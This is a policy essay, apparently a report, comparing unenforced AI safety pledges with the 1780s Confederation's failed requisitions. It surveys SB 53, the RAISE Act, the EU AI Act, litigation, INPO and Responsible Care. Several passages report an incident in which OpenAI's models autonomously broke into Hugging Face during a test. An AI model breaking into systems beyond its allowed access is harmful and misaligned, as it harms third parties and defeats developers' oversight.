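States could also help each other spot problems. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that they exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If that worked, a company would find it harder to give California and New York conflicting accounts.

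### The European Union's AI Act

The strongest penalties come from outside the United States. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then run tests that include attacks on the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents.

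The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model for itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

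The Act also gives developers a reason to write safety frameworks. Under a code of practice published in 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to adopt a framework and report to the Commission on how they apply it to each model. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet the Act's mandatory duties. A company that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Commission can therefore question whether a developer's precautions are good enough, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a developer to follow the precautions it chose.

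| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force; the attorney general is investigating OpenAI, but not necessarily under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Register; publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
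| European Union, AI Act | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

A developer could escape the European rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would give up a very large market. It could also use a dangerous model internally for some time before offering it to anyone. Americans might not want to rely on the European Commission to discover this, because the Commission's main interest is in risks to Europe.

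Foreign pressure on AI developers can at least target the one that broke the rules, since the European Commission can fine that developer alone. Britain, by contrast, punished American states for blocking the collection of debts by keeping forts whose loss hurt the whole union.

### Lawsuits over harm

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, so private parties who want to sue a developer generally need another law. Duball reports that the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco's Superior Court over the Hugging Face incident. They claim that OpenAI violated a California computer fraud statute and that it cannot excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously.

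Laws against hacking usually require someone to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI can argue that nobody there knew what the models were doing. If that argument succeeded, companies that watched their models less closely might face less liability. If it failed, every developer would have a financial reason to test behind stronger barriers, whatever its safety framework required.

Courts award damages for harm that has already happened, but they can issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop, before harm occurs. Florida's attorney general has asked for one. A company that disobeys one risks penalties for contempt of court, which a judge can increase until it complies, so an injunction comes closer to compulsion than a capped fine does. But judges issue injunctions to prevent breaches of existing law, so they cannot order a company to honour a safety pledge simply because it would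 be wise to.

Developers take the threat of lawsuits seriously enough to warn investors about it. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share offering that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that its products' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. Unpredictable liability may make a company careful, but it gives little guidance on which precautions would be enough, and a published standard would give more.

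### Misleading customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubted that this power would help enforce the 2023 White House pledge. They argued that a sceptical judge might wonder how the commission could enforce a voluntary agreement that it had not signed and whose subject it had no authority to regulate.

The Federal Trade Commission does not need to be a party to a pledge to bring a deception case over it, because such a case does not treat the pledge as a contract. The commission has to show that a company said something likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it mattered to their decisions. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company settled by accepting a binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The commission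 had made a company's own promise enforceable, but the fine came only after eight years and a second breach.

This approach is better suited to specific promises made to customers. If a company falsely advertises that outside experts tested a model before release, a customer who bought the model for sensitive work has an obvious complaint. A promise to governments to "prioritise" research on social harms is too vague to mislead many buyers, and few of them will have read it.

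The commission may be about to try. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports appeared on 30 September that it was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. The day before, Trump had left the commission out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse. If the commission brought a case, a federal body would be enforcing at least the honesty of a safety promise, without any new statute.

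Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Shareholders in a listed company, such as Meta or Google's parent Alphabet, can sue if it misleads them about something important to the value of their shares. A company that told investors it followed its safety framework while ignoring it would run a serious risk of being sued. But if a company warns investors that its models may cause harm, they will find it harder to claim later that it deceived them. The law encourages companies to disclose dangers, but does not always lead them to reduce those dangers. Any damages would also go to shareholders, not to the people an AI system had harmed.

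### Insurers and large customers

Customers and insurers can also write safety promises into their contracts with a developer. A bank that buys an AI service might insist on the right to see audit results and to cancel if the developer released a model without the promised tests. An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, unless the developer allowed inspections. Either could act without waiting for Congress, and losing a large customer could cost a developer far more than California's maximum fine.

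How well market pressure works depends on who would suffer from a broken promise. Customers have good reason to demand security for their own data, and developers have good reason to provide it. Both have less reason to pay to protect strangers. OpenAI's models broke into a company during a test, and no sales contract would have given every potential victim a say in how OpenAI ran that test. An insurer would have reason to protect strangers only if they could successfully sue its client. Market pressure therefore works best alongside liability and cannot replace it. These are inferences from how contracts and insurance work, and they don't show how much pressure developers feel at present.

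### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on matters within its powers. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI for several years, but the Senate removed the measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the failure to opposition among Republicans. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

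By April 2026, attempts to pre-empt state AI laws had "repeatedly failed", according to Axios. Cruz was still asking for a federal answer to the patchwork of state laws when he blocked Warner's bill in September. California's law remains in force, and New York continued preparing to enforce its own in November.

There is a reasonable case for one national rule. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so California's rules affect people who have no vote there. Separate laws also mean separate forms, deadlines and definitions. But the burden is smaller when states have similar requirements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, finds that California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It favors starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes too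 fast for detailed rules. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours will have little trouble meeting California's normal deadline of 15 days.

In the 1780s the states broke their promises, and Congress could not make them comply. On AI safety, states are among the few bodies in the country that can enforce a promise, and the federal government has so far declined to do so. More federal power would have helped Congress collect its requisitions and keep its treaty. Today, a federal law that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would weaken enforcement, because a developer could then break its published framework without facing a fine from California.

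California has already offered a compromise on incident reporting. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's own. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard then satisfies California's reporting requirement too, and breaks California law if it falls short. The state would keep its power to punish violations while the federal government set the reporting rules, but this requires a federal standard to be written first.

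## Which conditions of the 1780s hold for AI developers?

AI developers share the states' basic incentive problem, because a company that delays a model bears the losses from the delay while everyone shares the added safety. Their promises should be easier to enforce than the states' were, since governments can compel companies and no single company can veto a law. But outsiders struggle to see when a developer breaks a commitment, and companies that signed no commitments can build the same technology.

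The table compares ten conditions behind the Confederation's failure with the evidence on AI developers. The verdicts are inferences, because the scholars who studied requisitions were not writing about AI.

| Condition in the 1780s | For AI developers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No superior could compel the states | Fails | Governments can compel companies by law |
| One state could block reform | Fails | A statute needs no company's consent |
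| One state bore the cost and all shared the benefit | Holds | A delay costs one developer and protects everyone |
| States paid more readily when they gained privately | Holds in part | This fits the best-kept and worst-kept promises, but not all of them |
| States could have paid more than they did | Holds | The leading developers are very rich |
| States paid only if others paid | Holds in part | Frameworks allow for this, but some developers have held back alone |
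| Everyone could see who had not paid | Fails | Most of a developer's safety work is hidden |
| Membership was fixed | Fails | New and foreign developers need not sign |
| An outside power punished breaches | Holds in part | Outsiders can punish illegal conduct, but seldom a broken pledge |
| The failure built up slowly enough to correct | Holds in part | Small incidents give warning, but a disaster might not |

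### The power to compel and the power to block

No government stood above the American states, so nobody could make them pay. AI developers operate under several governments that can punish them, including California's and the European Union's. The federal government has powers too, although they were not created to enforce safety pledges. According to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, the Trump administration used its authority over exports to impose a "kill switch" in an episode involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brookings objects that this authority is opaque and lets officials bypass the laws Congress writes. Officials can use such a power to stop a developer, but their reasons may be unrelated to its pledges.

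The first condition therefore does not hold, even though the federal government has mostly chosen not to use its power over AI safety. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), by a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, explains that the September accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

Rhode Island and New York each blocked a national tax that most other states had accepted. No developer can block a federal law in this way, so this condition does not hold for AI developers either.

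Voluntary agreements are more vulnerable, since one careless rival can release Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones. In 1786 a committee of Congress suggested letting eleven states bind all thirteen. Developers could try a similar but milder rule, promising to adopt a precaution once, say, four of the six leading companies had agreed to it.

### Six developers instead of thirteen states

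Members of a smaller group are less tempted to leave a shared cost to others, but the temptation remains. When thirteen states share a benefit equally, a state that pays $100 towards something worth $200 in total recovers only $15.38. If six developers could each spend $100 million on safety, and each contribution produced $200 million in benefits shared equally among the six, a developer that contributed would recover $33.33 million from its own contribution and lose $66.67 million.

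This version makes the developers' position look better than it is, because most of the people an AI accident could harm do not work for them or own their shares. For a more realistic example, suppose that extra testing costs a developer $100 million and cuts its chance of a serious accident that year from 10 percent to 5 percent, and that an accident would cost it $1 billion in lawsuits and lost sales. On average, the testing saves the developer 5 percent of $1 billion, or $50 million, which is half of what it spends.

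If one developer's accident doesn't hurt the others, each company loses $50 million by testing, no matter how many others test. The six companies would then have no financial reason even to sign an agreement, although the public might gain a great deal from one.

Now suppose customers and politicians cannot tell the companies apart, so an accident at one also costs each of the other five $600 million. Each developer's testing then saves every other developer an average of $30 million. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars, compared with a year when nobody does the testing.

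| Other developers that test | Separate reputations: tests | Separate reputations: does not test | Shared reputation: tests | Shared reputation: does not test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | –50 | 0 | –50 | 0 |
| Three | –50 | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| All five | –50 | 0 | 100 | 150 |

With a shared reputation, all six developers gain $100 million if they all test, so they have good reason to agree to it. But each still does $50 million better by breaking the agreement. A shared reputation therefore gives developers, who would otherwise have no common interest in testing, the same collective action problem that the states had.

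In this example, an enforcer could solve the problem with a penalty of more than $50 million if it caught every offender. If it caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below both amounts.

Chemical companies do seem to share a reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how an accident at one company affected the share prices of others before and after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. An average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent before Bhopal and about 1.1 percent afterwards. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1.1 percent fall would be $11 billion.

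A company's failure can even hurt its competitors more than itself. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. But accidents explained very little of the movement in chemical companies' share prices, and investors may find it easier to tell AI companies apart than chemical companies.

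The condition about costs and benefits holds, although some precautions pay for themselves. In the example, a developer would test without any agreement if an accident would cost it more than $2 billion.

### Private benefits and the ability to pay

States were more likely to fill their quotas when paying brought them a private benefit. This condition holds in part for AI developers, since the best-kept and worst-kept of the 2023 White House commitments fit the pattern, but not all of the others do. The 2026 accord may repeat it. Rugaber and colleagues report that companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had already promised to, and a company can easily keep a promise to do what it already does.

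Coin was scarce in the 1780s, but the states could have sent Congress more of it. AI developers have even less excuse for not paying for an outside auditor. Rugaber and colleagues describe the companies at the White House meeting as spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and an auditor would cost very little by comparison. A small start-up might struggle to pay for one, but the companies that have made most of the promises would not.

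Time is scarcer for AI developers than money. A company can hire more auditors, but it cannot recover six weeks of delay when its rivals are only a few months behind. Still, a company that refuses a delay it could survive has made a choice, so this condition holds, and more clearly than it did for the states.

### Watching the others

Some states stopped paying when they saw others default. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all state in their safety frameworks that their actions may depend on what their rivals do. Yet two of them have sometimes held back alone. Anthropic postponed its next training run in November 2026, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the White House accord. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's approach "includes sometimes not training a model". These delays do not show how long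 a company would wait while a rival overtook it, so the condition holds in part.

The Board of Treasury could list what each state owed, but nobody can make such a list for AI developers, because their safety work is mostly hidden. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin lists this verification problem as one of three features of AI development that limit what any system of governance can achieve. Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can mislead by giving the impression that a company is acting when it has changed nothing.

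Secrecy has a mixed effect on companies that comply only if others do. A developer that cannot see its rivals breaking their commitments has less reason to break its own, but it also cannot see them complying and may assume they are not. The states' experience suggests that openness alone would not solve the problem, because Congress knew which states had not paid and could not make them pay. Even so, an enforcer must find a breach before it can act, so secrecy makes developers' promises harder to enforce than the states' were.

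The Articles bound thirteen named states, while the accord has six signatories, including Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. A developer that never signed breaks no promise by doing what the signatories have promised not to do. Koonin points out that the knowledge needed to build AI is published, that anyone can buy computing power, and that no single jurisdiction can control which capabilities exist.

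The condition of a fixed membership does not hold for AI developers, which again makes their position worse than the states'. The cost of training the most capable models limits the number of serious newcomers, but it does not keep out well-funded foreign ones. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump's remark "Why would I want to do anything?" made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further.

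### Outside punishment and the time to correct mistakes

Britain kept its western forts partly because states had broken the peace treaty. Developers also face outsiders who can hurt them, including foreign regulators, customers and people who sue over harm. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the pact with the EU's approach in its headline. But these outsiders mostly enforce laws and contracts, not voluntary promises, so the condition holds in part.

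The Confederation failed gradually. The states' arrears grew for years, and Congress stopped paying interest to France without provoking an invasion, so Americans had time to see the problem and argue about remedies. AI has also produced early warnings, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Robin Jia, a computer scientist whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve.

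Companies and governments can learn from a break-in that does limited damage, but they might not get the chance after a more serious failure. Brookings lists the creation of new viruses and the disruption of critical infrastructure among the risks that most need common standards, and either could do great harm within weeks. Whether the last condition holds depends on whether a limited or a serious failure comes first.

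### INPO: peer review with a regulator behind it

The comparison with the 1780s would be more convincing if unenforced promises had also failed in modern industries. American nuclear power looks at first like a counterexample. In December 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They understood that they shared a reputation. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," INPO's founding chairman said.

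The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At the time, a team of about 20 people inspected each plant every two years and spent two weeks on site. About a third of the team worked for INPO permanently, and the rest came on loan from the industry. Reviewers on loan for a single inspection could not come from the company under review.

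INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes how INPO also tracks equipment performance and incidents between inspections, and lets companies compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

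Embarrassment in front of peers probably helped, but INPO also had stronger means of pressure. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ran its own inspections and could close a plant, and INPO told it about serious problems. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed particular problems.

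A poor grade also carried a financial penalty, because a plant's grade affected what its owner paid the industry's collective insurer. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had already made the companies insurers of each other, because all of them would have to contribute after a large enough accident. He thinks a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

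In the six-developer example, insurance that shared the cost of accidents among the developers would give each one a reason to inspect the others, and a premium that rose by more than $50 million after a bad grade would give each a reason to do its own testing.

King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees that judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In any case, INPO had at least two enforcers, so its record does not show that promises work without one.

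AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) lists what set nuclear power apart: the industry had a single transforming crisis, its companies served different regions and competed less, and they used almost identical technology with few secrets to protect. Ellis, who had run INPO, still thought self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient". AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks inside their companies.

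INPO may also be losing one of its advantages. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining. A scheme that worked for established companies with a common history may have less influence over newcomers, and AI has more of them than the nuclear industry does.

### Responsible Care: a pledge without an enforcer

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a better test of an unenforced pledge. The American trade association adopted it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a long fall in public trust. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For instance, companies had to keep reducing their waste but could choose how much and by what method.

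Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check them. The association could expel members, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one for breaking the codes. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks have much the same design, because the company sets the threshold and judges whether it has complied.

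King and Lenox tested the programme with government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same industry.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members did not clean up faster than other companies. In some calculations, members cleaned up more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm.

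Over the same period the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, but after 1990 progress sped up only among companies outside the programme, so the overall drop was not proof that the pledge was working. AI developers' safety practices may also improve for reasons unrelated to their pledges, and it would be easy to credit the pledges by mistake. Comparing signatories with other developers would help, although nearly all the leading developers have signed something.

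Two later studies of the years 1988 to 2001 found that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants, a worse result than King and Lenox's. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3 percent.

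Those figures imply about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66, or about 15 percent of that rate. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller reduction would have saved the industry $180 million a year.

The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution because members gained a private benefit from preventing accidents. An explosion injures a company's own staff and damages its plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The studies did not test this explanation, but it fits what Dougherty found about the states.

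Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, an average accident at a member company no longer did noticeable damage to other companies' share prices. Non-members' shares gained as much protection as members' did. If members really were having fewer accidents, investors may have had good reason to trust them more. But King and Lenox warn that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. A pledge that reassures the public too early may remove the pressure that led companies to sign it.

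The association later required members to get certification from outside auditors. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants before and after the change in 2005 and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result is discouraging for the White House accord, which relies heavily on outside auditors and gives them no power to act on what they find.

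### Do unenforced promises always fail?

The National Commission on the oil spill describes two more cases in which voluntary schemes failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Also in 2008, a dam holding coal ash collapsed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. Regulators had left such waste to a voluntary plan by electricity companies. The National Commission chose these cases to illustrate a danger, so we cannot infer from them how often voluntary schemes fail.

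Responsible Care, the chemical industry's pledge, shows that a pledge with no real sanctions can still do some good. But when nobody enforces a promise, people tend to keep the parts that benefit them and neglect the rest, as both the chemical companies and the states did. AI developers would then comply well with pledges on security and product testing, and less well with pledges that require long delays or address risks that fall mainly on strangers.

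In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who worked on two of the chemical studies, says successful schemes drew on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. They also had clear and impartial checks on members. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that self-regulation will play a larger part in AI because Congress is slow and courts have weakened federal agencies. If so, the threat of regulation that King thought important may be less credible than it was for the nuclear industry.

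### Are companies too unlike sovereign states?

A critic could accept all of this and still reject the comparison with the 1780s. The American states had their own voters, courts and militias. A company exists only because the law allows it to, and a court can fine it, give orders to its directors or close it down. On this view the Confederation failed because its members were sovereign, so we can't draw lessons about companies from its failure.

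Sovereignty explains why Congress could not collect what the states owed, but not why the states wanted to keep the money. The model Dougherty and Cain used assumes only that each member pays its own costs and receives part of a common benefit, so it does not require the members to be sovereign. Chemical companies were subject to American courts and regulators throughout, yet members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, did no better on pollution than companies that had not joined.

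The critic can reasonably reply that law can affect companies even when nobody enforces it. A developer that expects Congress to act may keep its promises to avoid a statute. No state in 1785 faced that threat. If developers take it seriously, they should therefore keep more of their promises than the states did. Trump made the threat less credible on the day of the accord, when he said the government would not limit the development of AI, but California and the European Union have made it more credible.

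Limited liability makes the problem worse for companies than it was for the states, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. An accident that did $10 billion of damage would wipe out a developer worth $10 billion, so the developer has little more financial reason to prevent one that would do $500 billion. A state could not go bankrupt and disappear, and its citizens had to live in the union it had left short of money.

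Studies of Responsible Care are better evidence than the Confederation of how companies behave, since they compare members with non-members across thousands of chemical plants. But Responsible Care was never law. The Confederation is still useful evidence because the states had a binding legal duty to pay, and most of the money still did not arrive. This matters for AI because officials have described the accord as "morally binding" and its deadlines as binding, and Congress could one day write the same promises into a statute without a penalty. The experience of the 1780s suggests that neither the binding language nor such a statute would change much unless someone could also make the companies comply.

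## What did the Constitution of 1787 change, and would current AI proposals do the same?

The Constitution gave the federal government its own taxes and courts, and laws that applied directly to individuals, so it no longer needed the thirteen state legislatures to carry out its decisions. It soon began paying its foreign creditors, but it did not settle the old debts to British merchants until 1802. Three AI bills in Congress and a plan from Anthropic's chief executive would let the federal government block a dangerous model. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a full enforcer. The FRONTIER Act would mostly supply information, because it contains no binding safety standards.

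### Laws that amounted to advice

In April 1787, Madison listed the unpaid requisitions first among the union's faults. He wrote that the problem arose "so naturally from the number and independent authority of the States" that every similar confederacy had suffered from it. He therefore did not think more public-spirited legislatures would solve it.

In the seventh point of *Vices of the Political System*, Madison wrote that "a sanction is essential to the idea of law", and Congress's laws had none. Even well-meaning states had reasons to disobey, because any national measure would burden some of them more than others and local politicians could win favour by exaggerating the unfairness. An AI developer could make a similar complaint, because a rule that delays new models most hurts the company that is about to release one.

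Hamilton identified the same problem in public. He wrote in *Federalist 15* that laws without a penalty "amount to nothing more than advice or recommendation". *Federalist 21* lists ordinary penalties that Congress could not impose, such as fining a disobedient state or suspending its privileges.

In number 16 of *The Federalist*, Hamilton explained how a state could defeat Congress without openly defying it. When a national measure needed a state legislature's help, the legislators had "only NOT TO ACT, or TO ACT EVASIVELY". They could let a tax bill lapse without voting against the union. If federal officers could collect the tax themselves, a state that wanted to stop them would have to break the law openly, and Hamilton expected few to go that far. He thought sending an army against a delinquent state would be worse than useless, because other delinquents would join it and might ask a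 foreign power for help.

### Why the Convention gave up on force

In May 1787, Edmund Randolph presented a plan from the Virginia delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia. One provision would have let the union use force against a state that failed in its duty. Madison had helped draft a similar power for Congress in 1781, but on 31 May he asked the Convention to postpone this one, and nobody objected. He said that force against a state would look "more like a declaration of war, than an infliction of punishment", and that the state might treat the union as dissolved.

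William Paterson of New Jersey revived the idea two weeks later in a rival plan. His plan would have let Congress tax imports, kept requisitions for any further money, and allowed Congress to use force against states that disobeyed. Randolph called coercion "impracticable, expensive, cruel to individuals". On 19 June the Convention preferred the Virginia plan by seven states to three, with Maryland divided.

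The Constitution let Congress tax people and goods directly. States could no longer tax imports for revenue without Congress's consent, issue paper money, or weaken existing contracts. They could not make creditors accept anything but gold and silver, which ruled out laws like South Carolina's that let debtors pay in land. Federal courts could hear cases about treaties and suits by foreigners. The Supremacy Clause made federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and bound state judges to follow them. It covered existing treaties, including the peace with Britain.

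Madison wanted Congress to be able to veto state laws, but the Convention refused on 17 July. Luther Martin of Maryland then proposed what became the Supremacy Clause, adapted from a clause in Paterson's defeated plan. Madison's veto would have required Congress to read every state's laws, a task Jay had found hard in 1786. Under Martin's clause, a British merchant who was owed money had a reason to find the offending law himself and challenge it in court.

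Oliver Ellsworth told Connecticut's ratifying convention in January 1788 that the choice was between "a coercion of law" and "a coercion of arms". He preferred the first because it punished only the individuals who disobeyed.

### Nine states instead of thirteen

Under the Articles, one legislature could block any of these changes. The Convention avoided this by letting the Constitution take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine states had approved it. Rhode Island could no longer hold back the others by staying out.

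This broke the amendment rule in Article XIII. One justification was Madison's argument that one state's breach of the Articles released the others. By 1787 every state had probably broken them in some way, so the same argument would have justified any state in leaving the union.

New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788, and Virginia and New York followed by the end of July. North Carolina waited until November 1789. Rhode Island joined on 29 May 1790 by 34 votes to 32, eleven days after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. No state had a legal duty to join the new union, but a state that stayed out now risked losing trade.

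### Money for the union and its creditors

Federal import duties took effect on 1 August 1789 and brought in about $4.4 million by the end of 1791. That was roughly $152,000 a month, more than three times the $46,000 a month in specie that the states had sent between 1784 and mid-1786. Some of the difference was money the states had previously collected through their own import duties, and trade was also recovering. But the federal government no longer had to ask thirteen legislatures for the money.

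At the end of 1789 the government owed foreign lenders about $1.64 million in overdue interest. Treasury Secretary Hamilton paid France mainly with new Dutch loans, much as Congress had earlier borrowed from the Dutch to pay Dutch interest. But Congress could now pledge customs revenue to repay the lenders. The two countries settled the rest of the debt to France in 1795, when the United States exchanged it for American bonds.

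Congress now had the power to tax, but it still treated American bondholders worse than foreign creditors. Under the funding law of August 1790, Americans could exchange their old bonds for new ones, but a third of the principal would earn no interest until 1801. The bonds they got for overdue interest paid only 3 percent.

### *Ware v. Hylton* and the British debts

The Judiciary Act of 1789 let foreigners sue in federal court over sums above $500. British creditors filed hundreds of suits in Virginia, and the Supreme Court decided one of them, *Ware v. Hylton*, on 7 March 1796.

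Daniel Hylton's firm had owed money to British merchants since before the Revolutionary War. In April 1780 it paid about £930 of the debt into Virginia's loan office in paper money, as state law allowed. At that spring's rate of about sixty to one, the payment was worth about £16 in coin. A federal circuit court ruled that it discharged that part of the debt. John Marshall, later chief justice, defended the ruling before the Supreme Court and lost.

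Justice Samuel Chase accepted that Virginia had been free to pass the law during the war. But the peace treaty had promised that creditors would meet no legal obstacle, and the Supremacy Clause made that promise override the state's law. The creditor could therefore recover the money from Hylton. The judgment applied to the debtor, so the court did not have to threaten Virginia or wait for its legislature to repeal the law.

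The decision came more than twelve years after the treaty, and by then many creditors had died or lost their evidence. Debts of $500 or less still had to go through state courts. The Jay Treaty of 1794 set up a commission to decide what the United States owed to creditors whom American laws had prevented from collecting. The commissioners quarrelled over which claims to accept, and the American members withdrew in 1799.

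In January 1802 the two governments agreed to settle the debts for £600,000, or about $2.66 million, payable in three yearly instalments. Creditors had claimed more than £5 million, though many of their claims were doubtful. Federal taxpayers paid debts that Virginia planters and others had avoided. A state's breach still cost the whole union money, but the union could now pay and end the dispute.

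### The forts, and the limits of enforcement

Britain handed over its American forts in the summer and autumn of 1796, almost thirteen years after promising to leave. Federal courts had weakened its excuse for staying, but Britain was also at war with France and did not want another enemy. The House of Representatives nearly disrupted the handover that April, when it approved the money for the Jay Treaty by only 51 votes to 48. Under the Articles, a treaty needed nine states to agree and then thirteen legislatures to cooperate. Once the president and Senate had approved a treaty under the Constitution, a narrow House majority was enough to fund it.

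States remained hard to sue. In *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793), the Supreme Court allowed a South Carolinian to sue Georgia over an unpaid wartime debt. Georgia refused to appear, and within two years the states ratified the Eleventh Amendment, which barred such suits. Hamilton's warning about commanding governments therefore still applied when a state was the defendant.

Individuals could also resist in large numbers. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked officers who were collecting a federal tax on whiskey, and President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. Eight years earlier, Congress had enlisted fewer than a hundred men against Shays. The federal government still sometimes needed an army, but now it could raise one, and it used this one to support the courts rather than to attack Pennsylvania's government.

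### Would narrower amendments have been enough?

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, mostly agreed that Congress needed more money, but they feared that the new government would absorb the states. *On Federalism and the Nature of the Union* describes their prediction that the states would be consolidated into one nation. Hamilton and Madison tried to answer that prediction in *The Federalist*.

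Many Anti-Federalists would have given Congress the import duties and kept a form of requisition for direct taxes, such as taxes on land. Massachusetts proposed this when it ratified in February 1788. Under its plan, Congress would first ask a state for its share and could collect the money itself, with 6 percent interest, only if the state failed to pay. Six other states recommended similar limits. The House rejected the idea in August 1789 by 39 votes to 9.

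The early revenue figures support the Anti-Federalists. Customs duties supplied more than 99 percent of federal income through 1791, and Congress levied no direct tax on land until 1798. Paterson's plan also had a supremacy clause and a national court. An amendment combining that clause and court with the import duties might have let Congress pay the foreign debt and opened the courts to British creditors, without granting the broader powers that worried its supporters.

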